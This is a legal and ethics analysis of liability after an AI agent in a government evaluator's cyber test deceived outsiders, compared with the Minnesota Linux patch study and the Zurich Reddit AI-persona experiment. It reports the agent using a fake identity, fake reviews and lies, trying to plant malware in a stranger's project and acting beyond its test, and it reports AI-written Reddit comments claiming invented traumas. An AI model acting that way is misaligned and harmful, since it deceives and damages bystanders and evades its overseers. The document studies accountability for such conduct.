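AISI is part of the British state, so an outsider with a good claim might still be unable to get a court to hear it. Governments have immunities, which limit where people can sue them and which of their own laws they must obey. An immunity can stop a court from deciding who was responsible for an act, but it doesn't make the act lawful. The British and American rules differ enough that the choice of court could determine the outcome. Someone in Demir's position would probably first consider suing in Texas.

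### A suit in an American court

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (GovInfo, *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*) makes foreign states immune from suit in US courts unless an exception applies. AISI isn't a legally separate body, so a claim against it is a claim against the United Kingdom.

One exception covers torts, but only claims for money for personal injury, death, or "damage to or loss of property" in the United States, which don't include a few lost evenings. It also excludes claims arising from libel, slander, misrepresentation or deceit, which rules out Demir's defamation claim and the maintainer's deceit claim. The deceit claim would fail here even if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code. The exception also excludes claims about a "discretionary function", which roughly means a policy choice that officials were free to make. AISI would say that giving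 its agents internet access was such a choice.

A claimant whose computer the agent had damaged could get past some of these limits, but would then face *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (Henderson, 2017). The plaintiff in that case, an Ethiopian-born American living in Maryland who used the name Kidane, said he had opened an email attachment that installed FinSpy, spyware sold only to governments. It recorded what his family did on the computer and reported to a server in Ethiopia. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to hear the case, holding that the "entire tort" must occur in the United States, including the act that led to the injury. The intent to spy, the programming and the start of the infection were all abroad, although the infection ended in Maryland when Kidane opened the attachment.

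EFF (2017), the digital rights group that helped represent Kidane, asked the court to reconsider and described FinSpy as Ethiopia's "digital agent", but the court declined. Hayward (2017), in *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, called the ruling a "dramatic, unexplained departure" from precedent. Courts in Texas don't have to follow the ruling, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas has also required the entire tort to occur in the United States.

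The term "digital agent" fits AISI's agent better than it fit FinSpy, because AISI's agent chose its own targets and wrote its own messages. A claimant might even argue that its lies originated in the United States, since AISI reached the model through its developer's API and the computing that produced "Lena Brandt" may have taken place on servers there. But people at AISI made the decisions that a court could call careless, such as leaving the connection open with nobody watching, and they presumably made them in Britain. Under *Doe*, that would probably be enough to defeat the claim.

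The appeals court didn't decide whether the exclusions for deceit and discretionary functions applied to Ethiopia. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) reports that the trial judge had held that the discretionary exclusion could not protect illegal conduct, and that somebody must have committed a serious federal crime if Kidane's account was true. AISI is better placed than Ethiopia was, since no human there seems to have had the intent that the American offences require.

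### Is testing an AI model a commercial activity?

The exclusions for libel and deceit limit only the tort exception, so an outsider has good reason to rely instead on the exception for claims based on a state's commercial activity. If the state acted abroad, the act must have had a direct effect in the United States.

Courts must look at an activity's nature, not its purpose, to decide whether it is commercial. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially by issuing bonds, even though it did so to stabilise its currency, because private companies issue bonds too. On that reasoning, AISI's public purpose is irrelevant, and private parties do similar things. Irregular, a company, supplies testing environments to Anthropic, and anyone can open a GitHub account.

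But the claim must be based on the commercial part of what happened. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), an American woman bought a rail pass from a travel agent in Massachusetts and lost her legs under a train in Austria. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue the Austrian state railway in the United States, because the core of her complaint was the accident, not the sale. The core of Demir's complaint would be a false comment in support of malware, which isn't trade. When the Democratic National Committee sued Russia for hacking its computers, a federal judge in New York held in 2019 that a cyberattack was not commercial activity.

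GitHub has a better argument because its complaint is about a contract. Agreeing to a website's terms is something private customers do, and the breach harmed a company in San Francisco. GitHub could also argue waiver, since a state that accepts California law and courts may have implicitly given up its immunity. But courts interpret implied waivers narrowly, and AISI would reply that neither an AI agent nor a researcher opening an account has the power to waive the United Kingdom's immunity.

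A government evaluator's immunity does not protect the developers. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a private Israeli company could not claim a foreign state's immunity on the ground that its customers were governments. An American outsider who can't sue AISI would therefore have a reason to sue Anthropic, even though AISI ran the test. Anthropic would blame AISI, and under Texas law a jury can assign a share of the fault to somebody who isn't in court, so the claimant might win but never collect AISI's share.

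The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the 1976 Act doesn't cover criminal prosecutions. The Act also doesn't cover most suits against individual officials. But judge-made law usually gives foreign officials a separate immunity for official acts, and the US State Department often advises courts on whether to grant it. AISI's staff would almost certainly ask for it, and the UK government would support them.

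### Suing the Crown in England

A claimant suing a UK government evaluator has better prospects in an English court, and can sue there even if they live in Texas. "The Crown" is the legal name for the UK's central government, and until 1948 nobody could sue it in tort. Section 2 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 made it liable, as a private person would be, for torts committed by its "servants or agents".

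The claimant would normally sue the department responsible, which in July 2026 was hard to identify. On 22 July, three days before the agents began to misbehave, the government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that AISI "will move" to the Cabinet Office as part of the breakup of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 6 August, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still described AISI as part of the old department. The 1947 Act allows the claimant to sue the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, if there is reasonable doubt about which department is responsible.

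A more serious problem is that section 2 makes the Crown liable for what a servant or agent did only if the claimant could have sued that servant or agent personally. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the word "agents" does not help. Treating a model like an employee is therefore even harder here than in a case against a private company, because an English judge would have to get around an Act of Parliament as well as the older cases. The claimant needs a human at AISI who committed a tort. No human there is known to have lied, which rules out deceit and leaves negligence, where claimants usually cannot recover purely financial losses.

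The English tort of misfeasance in public office applies only to public officials and covers financial loss. In *Three Rivers v Bank of England* (2000), a case brought by depositors in a collapsed bank, the House of Lords held that the official must have known that the act was unlawful and would probably injure the claimant, or have been recklessly indifferent to both. AISI's staff did not know about the agent's messages, so a claim would fail on the published facts. It would be much stronger if an official had watched the agent lie to the maintainer and let it continue.

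The data protection claim is simpler because the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly binds the Crown. A real Lena Brandt could also bring this claim, but she could not get an injunction against a department in ordinary civil proceedings, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows the court only to declare her rights instead.

The Crown has no general defence that its choices were matters of policy. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by while arresting a drug dealer in the street. The Supreme Court held that public bodies are liable in negligence on the same principles as everyone else. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on unintended harm concludes that the common law is flexible enough to deal with harm caused by AI. The statement doesn't bind any court, but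 the Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, a group of legal experts, so it would be slightly awkward for government lawyers to argue that the law has no answer.

### Could officials be guilty of computer misuse?

British courts presume that a statute doesn't bind the Crown unless Parliament said so or clearly implied it. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a prisoner wanted the authorities to enforce the law that makes smoking in public places a crime. The Supreme Court held that the law did not apply in state prisons because nothing in the Act showed that Parliament had meant to bind the Crown.

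The Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't mention the Crown either, so a prosecution of AISI's parent department would probably fail. Its staff are less protected because civil servants have no general immunity from criminal law, but they could cite *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904). In that case, a soldier had driven a steam engine above the speed limit on army business, and the court held that he was not guilty because the limit did not bind the Crown.

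That argument looks weak for hacking. Under section 13 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence services need a warrant for some kinds of hacking that would otherwise be an offence under the 1990 Act. Parliament is unlikely to have required a warrant if it thought that everyone working for the state was exempt.

AISI couldn't have obtained a warrant, because only the intelligence services, the military's intelligence chief and senior law enforcement officers can apply for one. Section 10 of the 1990 Act preserves powers of search and seizure and gives some protection to "enforcement officers", but these are people with a duty to investigate offences, and AISI's job is research. According to a ministerial statement on UK Parliament's website, even AISI's criminal misuse team exists to "conduct research" with the Home Office. When an MP asked in 2025 whether AISI would get statutory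 powers, the minister pointed to the existing regulators instead (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

Britain's Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 lets certain public bodies, including the police and the Food Standards Agency, authorize undercover officers and informants to commit crimes. AISI and its parent departments are not among those bodies, and an AI agent does not qualify as a human source.

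The exemption in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is no more useful. It covers "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement agencies or by a US intelligence agency. That excludes AISI, which isn't American, and a US testing institute, which isn't a law enforcement or intelligence agency. An intelligence agency that ran the test would still have to show that somebody had authorized the attack on the maintainer's project.

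### If an American agency had run the test

If the evaluator had been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Commerce Department, Demir could sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act makes the federal government liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be. Before suing, he would have to file a claim with the agency and wait up to six months for an answer.

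He would then face almost the same exclusions as in the suit against Britain, because Congress used similar wording in both laws. The government isn't liable for libel, slander, misrepresentation or deceit. The Supreme Court has read the misrepresentation exclusion to cover careless statements as well as lies. But in *Block v. Neal* (1983) it allowed a claim by a woman whose house had defects after officials failed to supervise the builders properly, because she did not need to prove that anyone had misled her. An outsider could make a similar argument about poor supervision if the agent had entered his computer without tricking anybody, but a maintainer who had merged the code because he believed "Lena Brandt" could not, since his loss would depend on the lie.

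The exclusion for discretionary functions may matter more. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said officials had licensed it without first obtaining test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion does not protect an official who disobeys a specific, binding rule, because the rule leaves the official no choice. An agency could therefore defend a lack of live monitoring as a policy judgment if it had no rule on the subject, but not if its staff had ignored a mandatory one. This gives government lawyers a reason to prefer vague guidance, even though evaluators need firm rules.

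Staff at a US federal evaluator would have more protection than AISI's staff. Since 1988, federal employees have been immune from ordinary tort claims over their work, and the claimant can sue only the government. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that employees keep this immunity even when an exclusion bars the claim against the government and leaves the claimant with nothing. In England, the claimant can sue the civil servant as well as the Crown, although the government normally pays if the civil servant acted honestly.

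### What the government has said about AISI's position

No minister, police force or prosecutor is known to have taken a public position on whether AISI or its staff broke the law. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, but the centre gives security advice and doesn't prosecute. AISI has also notified the people affected and plans an independent review by METR, but that review can't decide legal claims.

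The AI minister gave the fullest official account on 7 September. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the agents had acted in ways their operators "had not anticipated", which supports AISI on the question of intent. But he also said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That statement would strongly support a negligence claim, but the Bill of Rights 1689 restricts the use of parliamentary statements in court. The claimant might therefore have to rely on AISI's own report, in which AISI concedes that purpose-built monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner. Narayan did not mention compensation, the Computer Misuse Act or the police.

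MPs have asked more about the companies than about AISI. Three days before that statement, the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face but did not ask about AISI's own incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten gaps in how the UK governs AI.

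## How have human researchers who deceived strangers been treated?

Universities, online communities and occasionally courts have judged people who deceived strangers as part of a test. Two incidents closely resemble the AISI case. In one, researchers used false names to submit flawed code to the maintainers of an open-source project. In the other, researchers had AI models argue with people online under invented identities. Both groups deceived people on purpose, which AISI did not, but neither is known to have been sued or prosecuted.

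### Flawed code for Linux

In August 2020, Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, and Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student, tested whether an attacker could add security flaws unnoticed to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones. They sent its maintainers small code changes, or patches, that appeared to fix a bug but also introduced a flaw. One patch came from an address beginning "jameslouisebond". The researchers planned to reveal the flaws before anyone could merge a patch. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021) quotes the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, as finding that the researchers had sent the patches "under false identities".

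The experiment was small. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* counts five patches from two fake accounts, including one ordinary bug fix. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) leaves out the bug fix and counts four, and reports that one of them was valid because the attempt to insert a flaw had failed. Maintainers rejected the other three, though not always because they had spotted the flaw.

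The researchers did not ask the university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, before sending the patches. The board later decided that the study was not research on human subjects and gave the researchers an exemption letter. The researchers had not asked the maintainers either. Lu (2021), in *An open letter to the Linux community*, explained that maintainers who knew about the study "would be on the lookout" for the flawed patches.

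The maintainers reacted in April 2021, after a leading security conference had accepted the paper and more poor-quality patches had arrived from Minnesota. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux, banned the whole university from contributing, and developers began reverting and re-examining 190 of its earlier patches. The new patches turned out to be poor but good-faith work from a separate project, so the ban also affected people at Minnesota who had no part in the study. The Linux Foundation demanded a full account of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper. According to *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* in Tom's Hardware, the foundation also wanted future ethics reviews to ensure the consent of anyone the university experimented on.

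The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper within days. The advisory board found that none of the flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. On 9 May, Cook welcomed a second apology. The kernel's official documentation now lets researchers study developers' public work freely but requires explicit agreement before they experiment on the developers themselves.

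The programmer Giacomo Tesio defended the researchers. In a reply to Lu's letter, he thanked them for exposing a weakness and argued that such experiments only work if nobody knows about them. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, answered that everyone already knew Linux was short of reviewers, and that the people being tricked were checking patches in their spare time. Both points seem right. Secrecy was necessary to the experiment, but the finding was not surprising enough to justify taking up the maintainers' time.

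### Invented survivors on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their mind.

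*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that survive in a public archive. For each post, the experimenters' system generated sixteen possible replies, a model picked the most promising, and the system published it after a random delay. In 657 of the archived comments (43%), the AI claimed a personal identity or experience to support its argument. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter.

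Some replies also drew on a second model's guesses about the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their old posts. The researchers' instructions to that model, reprinted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch found that the researchers had not followed this advice. It was not binding, since Swiss law requires ethics approval mainly for research on health and the human body. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only on 17 March 2025, after it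 had ended. The moderators informed users on 26 April.

The university at first defended the work, though it had formally warned the principal investigator. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a reply in which the university described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university later told Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. It is hard to see why a university would discipline someone over a project that it said was not its own. Zurich's data protection commissioner was worried about the profiling of users but did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

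Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and dropped their plans to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data. No lawsuit is known to have followed. Reddit may have felt it already had most of what a court could give it, since damages for breaching its terms would probably have been small.

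The Zurich case helps show how much the lack of human intent matters in AISI's test. The Zurich researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted, so humans clearly knew about the lies. Even so, the main impersonation offences would not have covered most of these lies, because the accounts portrayed invented people and were not used to seek money or property.

### When may researchers deceive people without their consent?

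In the United States, federal rules known as the Common Rule govern research on people that the government funds or conducts, and many universities, including Minnesota, apply them more widely. A review board may waive consent only under these conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
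- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without that either.
- The waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will tell participants the relevant facts afterwards.

Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, gives a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), and adds that the knowledge gained must be worth it. She says a proper debriefing means telling people as soon as possible that they were part of a study, explaining why nobody asked for their consent, and letting them withdraw their data. Researchers who enter a community also need permission from whoever is in charge of it, as they would in a school. This last rule would have stopped the Zurich study, because the moderators said they would have refused permission.

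Hurst thinks that the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. But she admits that she might not have foreseen this if she had sat on the committee. Approving a deception in advance is harder when a model generates the lie, because the committee has to judge the range of claims the model might produce.

Researchers can often avoid deceiving people without their consent by recruiting participants who agree to take part without knowing everything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to conversations in which they weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, and the researchers corrected the false claims before participants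 who had seen them left.

### Why security tests often escape ethics review

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone about whom a researcher obtains information. Security researchers usually study a system, so a review board can conclude that its operators are not subjects, even if the researchers lie to them. The Minnesota board seems to have reasoned this way, because the researchers described their topic as the patching process and collected no personal information. A test that a company runs purely to improve its own defences may not count as research, since the rule covers only work meant to produce general knowledge. A private company that takes no federal research money usually doesn't have to follow the rule.

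Whether a study counts as research on a system or on its users depends partly on how the researchers describe it. In 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent students fake emails that seemed to come from their friends. About 72% gave up their passwords, compared with 16% when the email came from a stranger. The university's review board treated this as research on people. It let the researchers proceed without getting consent first, but required them to explain the study to the students afterwards. The Minnesota researchers could have described their work as a study of how maintainers respond to deceptive patches, and might then have faced the same conditions.

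AISI's internal Research Assurance Board approved the study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AISI's public account of the July incident mentions no such review of the cyber ranges. A lack of review would not be surprising, since a plan to run software agents in a simulated network appears to involve no human participants. The agent involved a person when it wrote to the maintainer, but no one was reviewing the work by then.

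### Lies that courts have tolerated

American courts have long accepted a limited amount of lying to expose discrimination. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, and Kent Willis, a white man, posed as apartment hunters near Richmond, Virginia. Havens told Willis it had vacancies and told Coleman it had none. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue although she had never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives every person a right to truthful information about available housing. The court was deciding whether the testers could sue, and it did not grant them immunity for their own lies. But it would make little sense to let testers enforce the law if their pretence were unlawful. The researchers in *Sandvig* relied on this tradition when they planned their fake job seekers.

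Undercover reporters have had a more mixed reception. In 1992, two ABC reporters used false résumés to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how its staff handled meat. Food Lion sued for fraud, trespass and disloyalty, and a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. In 1999, a federal appeals court reduced this to $2 in *Food Lion v. ABC*. The fraud claim failed because Food Lion could not show that the lies had caused it a loss, since the reporters had done the work it paid them for. The remaining $2 was for trespass and disloyalty, because the reporters had filmed for ABC in areas closed to the public while Food Lion was paying them.

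Phishing exercises, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks, rarely reach court. The employer owns the systems and can set rules for its workforce, so its permission covers most of what happens, but that permission does not make every lie acceptable. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy apologised for a test email that promised staff a $650 holiday bonus and drew about 500 responses. The employer's permission also does not bind a company whose name the fake email uses. In 2021 a domain-name panel ruled for Facebook against the security company Proofpoint, whose phishing exercises used misspelled versions of Facebook's web addresses.

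### The outsider nobody meant to deceive

| | Who was deceived? | Was that person's conduct being tested? | Who had consented? | How far did the lie go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Housing testers** | A rental company | Yes, for illegal discrimination | Nobody on the company's side | A false interest in renting |
| **Food Lion reporters** | An employer | Yes, for food safety | The employer, to a false applicant | False résumés, then secret filming |
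| **Phishing exercise** | Employees | Yes, for carelessness | The employer | One email, followed by an explanation |
| **Linux patches** | Maintainers | Partly, as part of the review process | Nobody | False names and planted flaws |
| **Reddit experiment** | Forum users | Yes, for how they responded to arguments | Nobody | Invented traumas and profiling |
| **AISI test** | A maintainer and bystanders | No, AISI was testing the model | Nobody outside the test | Fake reviewers and malware, with more lies when challenged |

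A housing tester needs the rental agent's answer as evidence. AISI, by contrast, had no use for the maintainer's answer to "Lena Brandt", because it wanted to know whether a model could get through a simulated network. Demir had even less to do with the purpose of the test, since he became involved only because he noticed that something was wrong.

AISI is less blameworthy than either group of university researchers because no human there decided to deceive anybody. But that also means nobody weighed the risk to the maintainer or decided where the lies should stop. AISI's agent had no limits like those the university researchers set. The Minnesota researchers planned to keep the flaws they submitted out of the finished kernel, and the Zurich researchers read each comment before posting it.

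If AISI had asked a review board to waive consent, it would have struggled to show that it needed to involve strangers. Its researchers later measured the same behaviour in simulated challenges with no real people. They could reply that some models behave better when they recognise a simulation, so only tests on the real internet are reliable. That is a serious scientific argument, and the Minnesota researchers made the same one about forewarned maintainers, but it does not reduce the risk. Trying to plant malware in a stranger's software is more than minimal risk on any reasonable view.

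AISI did better on debriefing. It worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agents had contacted, and it published an account about a week after discovering what had happened. The Reddit users didn't learn what had happened until more than a month after the researchers had told the moderators. Evaluators who publish an agent's conversations should also consider the privacy of the people in them. The Minnesota researchers did not publish their three flawed patches until the maintainers who had replied agreed, because the patches would have identified them.

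None of these ethical rules gives an outsider a right to sue, but they could help a court decide what a careful evaluator would have done. A claimant could point out that since 2021 anyone who tests software has had reason to know that maintainers object to spending unpaid time on planted code. This would be evidence of carelessness, but not of a loss.

The 2023 TaskRabbit exchange is closer to the Zurich experiment than to AISI's test, because researchers were involved while the model deceived a stranger. The worker was the only person in the exchange who did not know it was an experiment, but a board that followed the Minnesota board's reasoning would probably have said he was not a research subject, since the researchers were studying GPT-4.

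## What legal protection does good-faith testing already have?

An ethics committee's approval may reassure a researcher's employer, but it doesn't prevent a prosecution or a lawsuit. Other protections might, and their strength depends on who grants them. A company's promise not to sue binds only that company. Prosecutors can adopt a policy of not bringing charges, but they can change it later. A legislature can rewrite the offence itself, and courts then have to apply the new version. Most of these protections assume that a human looks for a flaw in a particular computer and then reports it, which is quite different from what happened in July.

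### Companies that promise not to sue

Software companies generally want independent researchers to report security flaws, so many publish a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from specified liability if they meet stated conditions. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, supplies standard wording, and HackerOne (2026) launched a version for AI research on 20 January. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the new version covers tests of how a model behaves, including attempts to get past its safety features. A company that adopts it declares good-faith testing to be authorized and promises not to take legal action over it. The company can't withdraw the promise retroactively, and it isn't supposed to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith.

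Within its scope, a promise like this also helps protect testers from prosecution, because a company that authorizes tests of its own computers removes a central part of any criminal hacking case.

AI developers have been slower to offer such promises. Testing a model's safeguards can easily breach the developer's usage policy, and the developer can then close the researcher's account or sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it. HackerOne's wording for AI research helps only where a company adopts it. New programmes on the platform get the traditional safe harbour by default but have to switch on the AI version themselves.

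AISI had little need for these protections because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to its tests. It needed protection from GitHub, the maintainer and Demir instead.

GitHub has a safe harbour for people who look for flaws in its systems under its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports. It promises not to sue these researchers or report them to the police for "accidental or good faith violations" of the programme's policy. AISI's lawyers could point to the word "accidental", but AISI was not taking part in the programme, and its agent was trying to get malware into a project that GitHub hosts, not looking for flaws in GitHub to report.

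Under the same terms, GitHub may share some details of a report with an affected third party, but only after that party has promised not to sue the researcher. GitHub asks for this separate promise because its own would not bind anyone else. Nobody asked the maintainer to make such a promise to AISI, and he did not make one.

### The Justice Department's policy on security research

On 19 May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of the kind of device or service they accessed, or of its users. HackerOne's definition of good faith is almost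 identical. IBM (2025) uses a similar one in its safe harbour, but also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM.

The harm condition concerns how the researcher designed the work, so an accident does not automatically remove the protection. AISI could say that it built simulated networks to give its agents harmless targets. A prosecutor would answer that a test designed to avoid *any* harm would not have given those agents an open, unmonitored internet connection.

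AISI would have more trouble with the rest of the definition. It was measuring how well a model could hack, not looking for a flaw in GitHub or in Demir's container. The results might make AI models safer, but AI models are a different class of technology from the computers the agent reached. Crowell's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the evidence must show both that the conduct consisted of good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to. AISI intended to do research, but not to plant malware in a stranger's project.

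The policy is more useful for false accounts. It lists conduct that is not enough by itself for a federal charge, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites and using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits pseudonyms. An agent's invented GitHub profile is very similar to these examples. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act. A prosecutor who wants to charge against the specialists' advice must inform the deputy attorney general and sometimes get approval.

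None of this gives defendants an enforceable right. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reported legal experts' warning that researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court or against civil claims. The policy also covers only one federal statute, so it does not prevent a charge of wire fraud. State prosecutors don't have to follow it. The Coalfire testers in Iowa faced a burglary charge under state law, and a prosecutor in Philadelphia who wanted to pursue the false murder tip would also use state law. The department is not known to have withdrawn the policy, but it could do so without Congress's approval.

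### The copyright ruling on AI red-teaming

Researchers who test AI models have also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers requested one for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI. They wanted to use adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, and feared that getting past a platform's safeguards might break the law.

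The Federal Register (2024) published the refusal on 28 October. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, accepted that the research was important. But she found that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. A company can close a researcher's account even if copyright law permits the research. The Librarian agreed and urged Congress to look at the wider problem.

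Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, it clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. If that is right, most researchers didn't need the exemption. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these rules, also thought that section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research, but it thought certain prompts might violate it and supported an exemption.

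The Librarian did renew an older exemption for good-faith security research, and nobody opposed the renewal. Under its terms, research that qualifies may still break other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Demir's complaint has nothing to do with copyright, so neither the exemption nor the refusal would affect a claim based on it.

### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium and Portugal have written protection for security researchers into their criminal law. In both countries, a researcher may sometimes look for flaws in a system without the owner's consent. Because these laws deal with people who have not consented, they are more relevant to outsiders than anything a company can promise.

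Belgium has had such a rule since February 2023 and now includes it in its 2024 cybersecurity law. It protects anyone, professional or amateur, from the main hacking offences if they have no fraudulent or harmful intent and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm that a flaw exists. To keep that protection, they must also send a first report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it, and a full report within 72 hours. They need the centre's agreement before they publish anything. For some sensitive bodies, such as the police and the intelligence services, they need written permission before they start.

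Portugal added a similar rule to its cybercrime law by decree in December 2025. It covers only flaws that the researcher did not create. The researcher may not seek any economic advantage beyond normal pay, must report the flaw immediately, and must keep the findings confidential. Computer Weekly reports that the researcher must also delete any data within 10 days of the owner resolving the problem. The decree explicitly rules out methods including phishing, social engineering and malware.

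AISI's agent would fail almost all of these conditions. It used social engineering and malware, and it would itself have created the flaw in myNetwork. AISI could truthfully say that its staff had no harmful intent, and it reported the incident quickly once it knew. But an evaluator can't meet a requirement to use proportionate methods by showing that the agent chose them.

The rules might work well for a more conventional test. Suppose a security company in Lisbon sets an AI agent to look for flaws in an online shop without asking the shop. The agent finds that anyone can read other customers' invoices by changing a number in a web address. It looks at one invoice to confirm this and stops, and the company reports the flaw the same day. The company has a good claim to protection. If the agent instead writes to the shop's help desk as "Marta from accounts" and talks an employee into resetting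 a password, the company has probably lost its protection, even if the flaw is just as real and it reports it just as promptly.

Even in the first version, the law protects the company only against prosecution and gives it no general defense if a customer sues over the invoice.

### Britain's unfinished defence

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith research, and Parliament has repeatedly discussed adding one. The CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* records that sponsors withdrew a series of amendments, from one to a data bill in January 2025 to one to a cybersecurity bill in February 2026. Some were modest. According to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), an opposition proposal that February would only have required the government to review whether the basic unauthorised access offence needs a defence.

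In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence. The government's plans for new laws, set out in the King's Speech of May 2026, included reform of the Act. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* quotes official briefing notes saying that a National Security Bill would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", but the notes did not explain how. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that the government had not published a draft and expected to introduce the bill later in the year.

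A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the unpublished plans, citing people briefed by officials. The defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real. They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people then held. They would also have to carry out the tests themselves rather than direct anyone else to do so.

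That last condition would be a serious problem for anyone who tests with AI agents. According to the sources, the plans did not address whether an agent's work could count as its user's. On a natural reading it could not, because someone who starts an agent and comes back the next morning has not personally carried out the test. The condition would arguably exclude even an agent that only scans.

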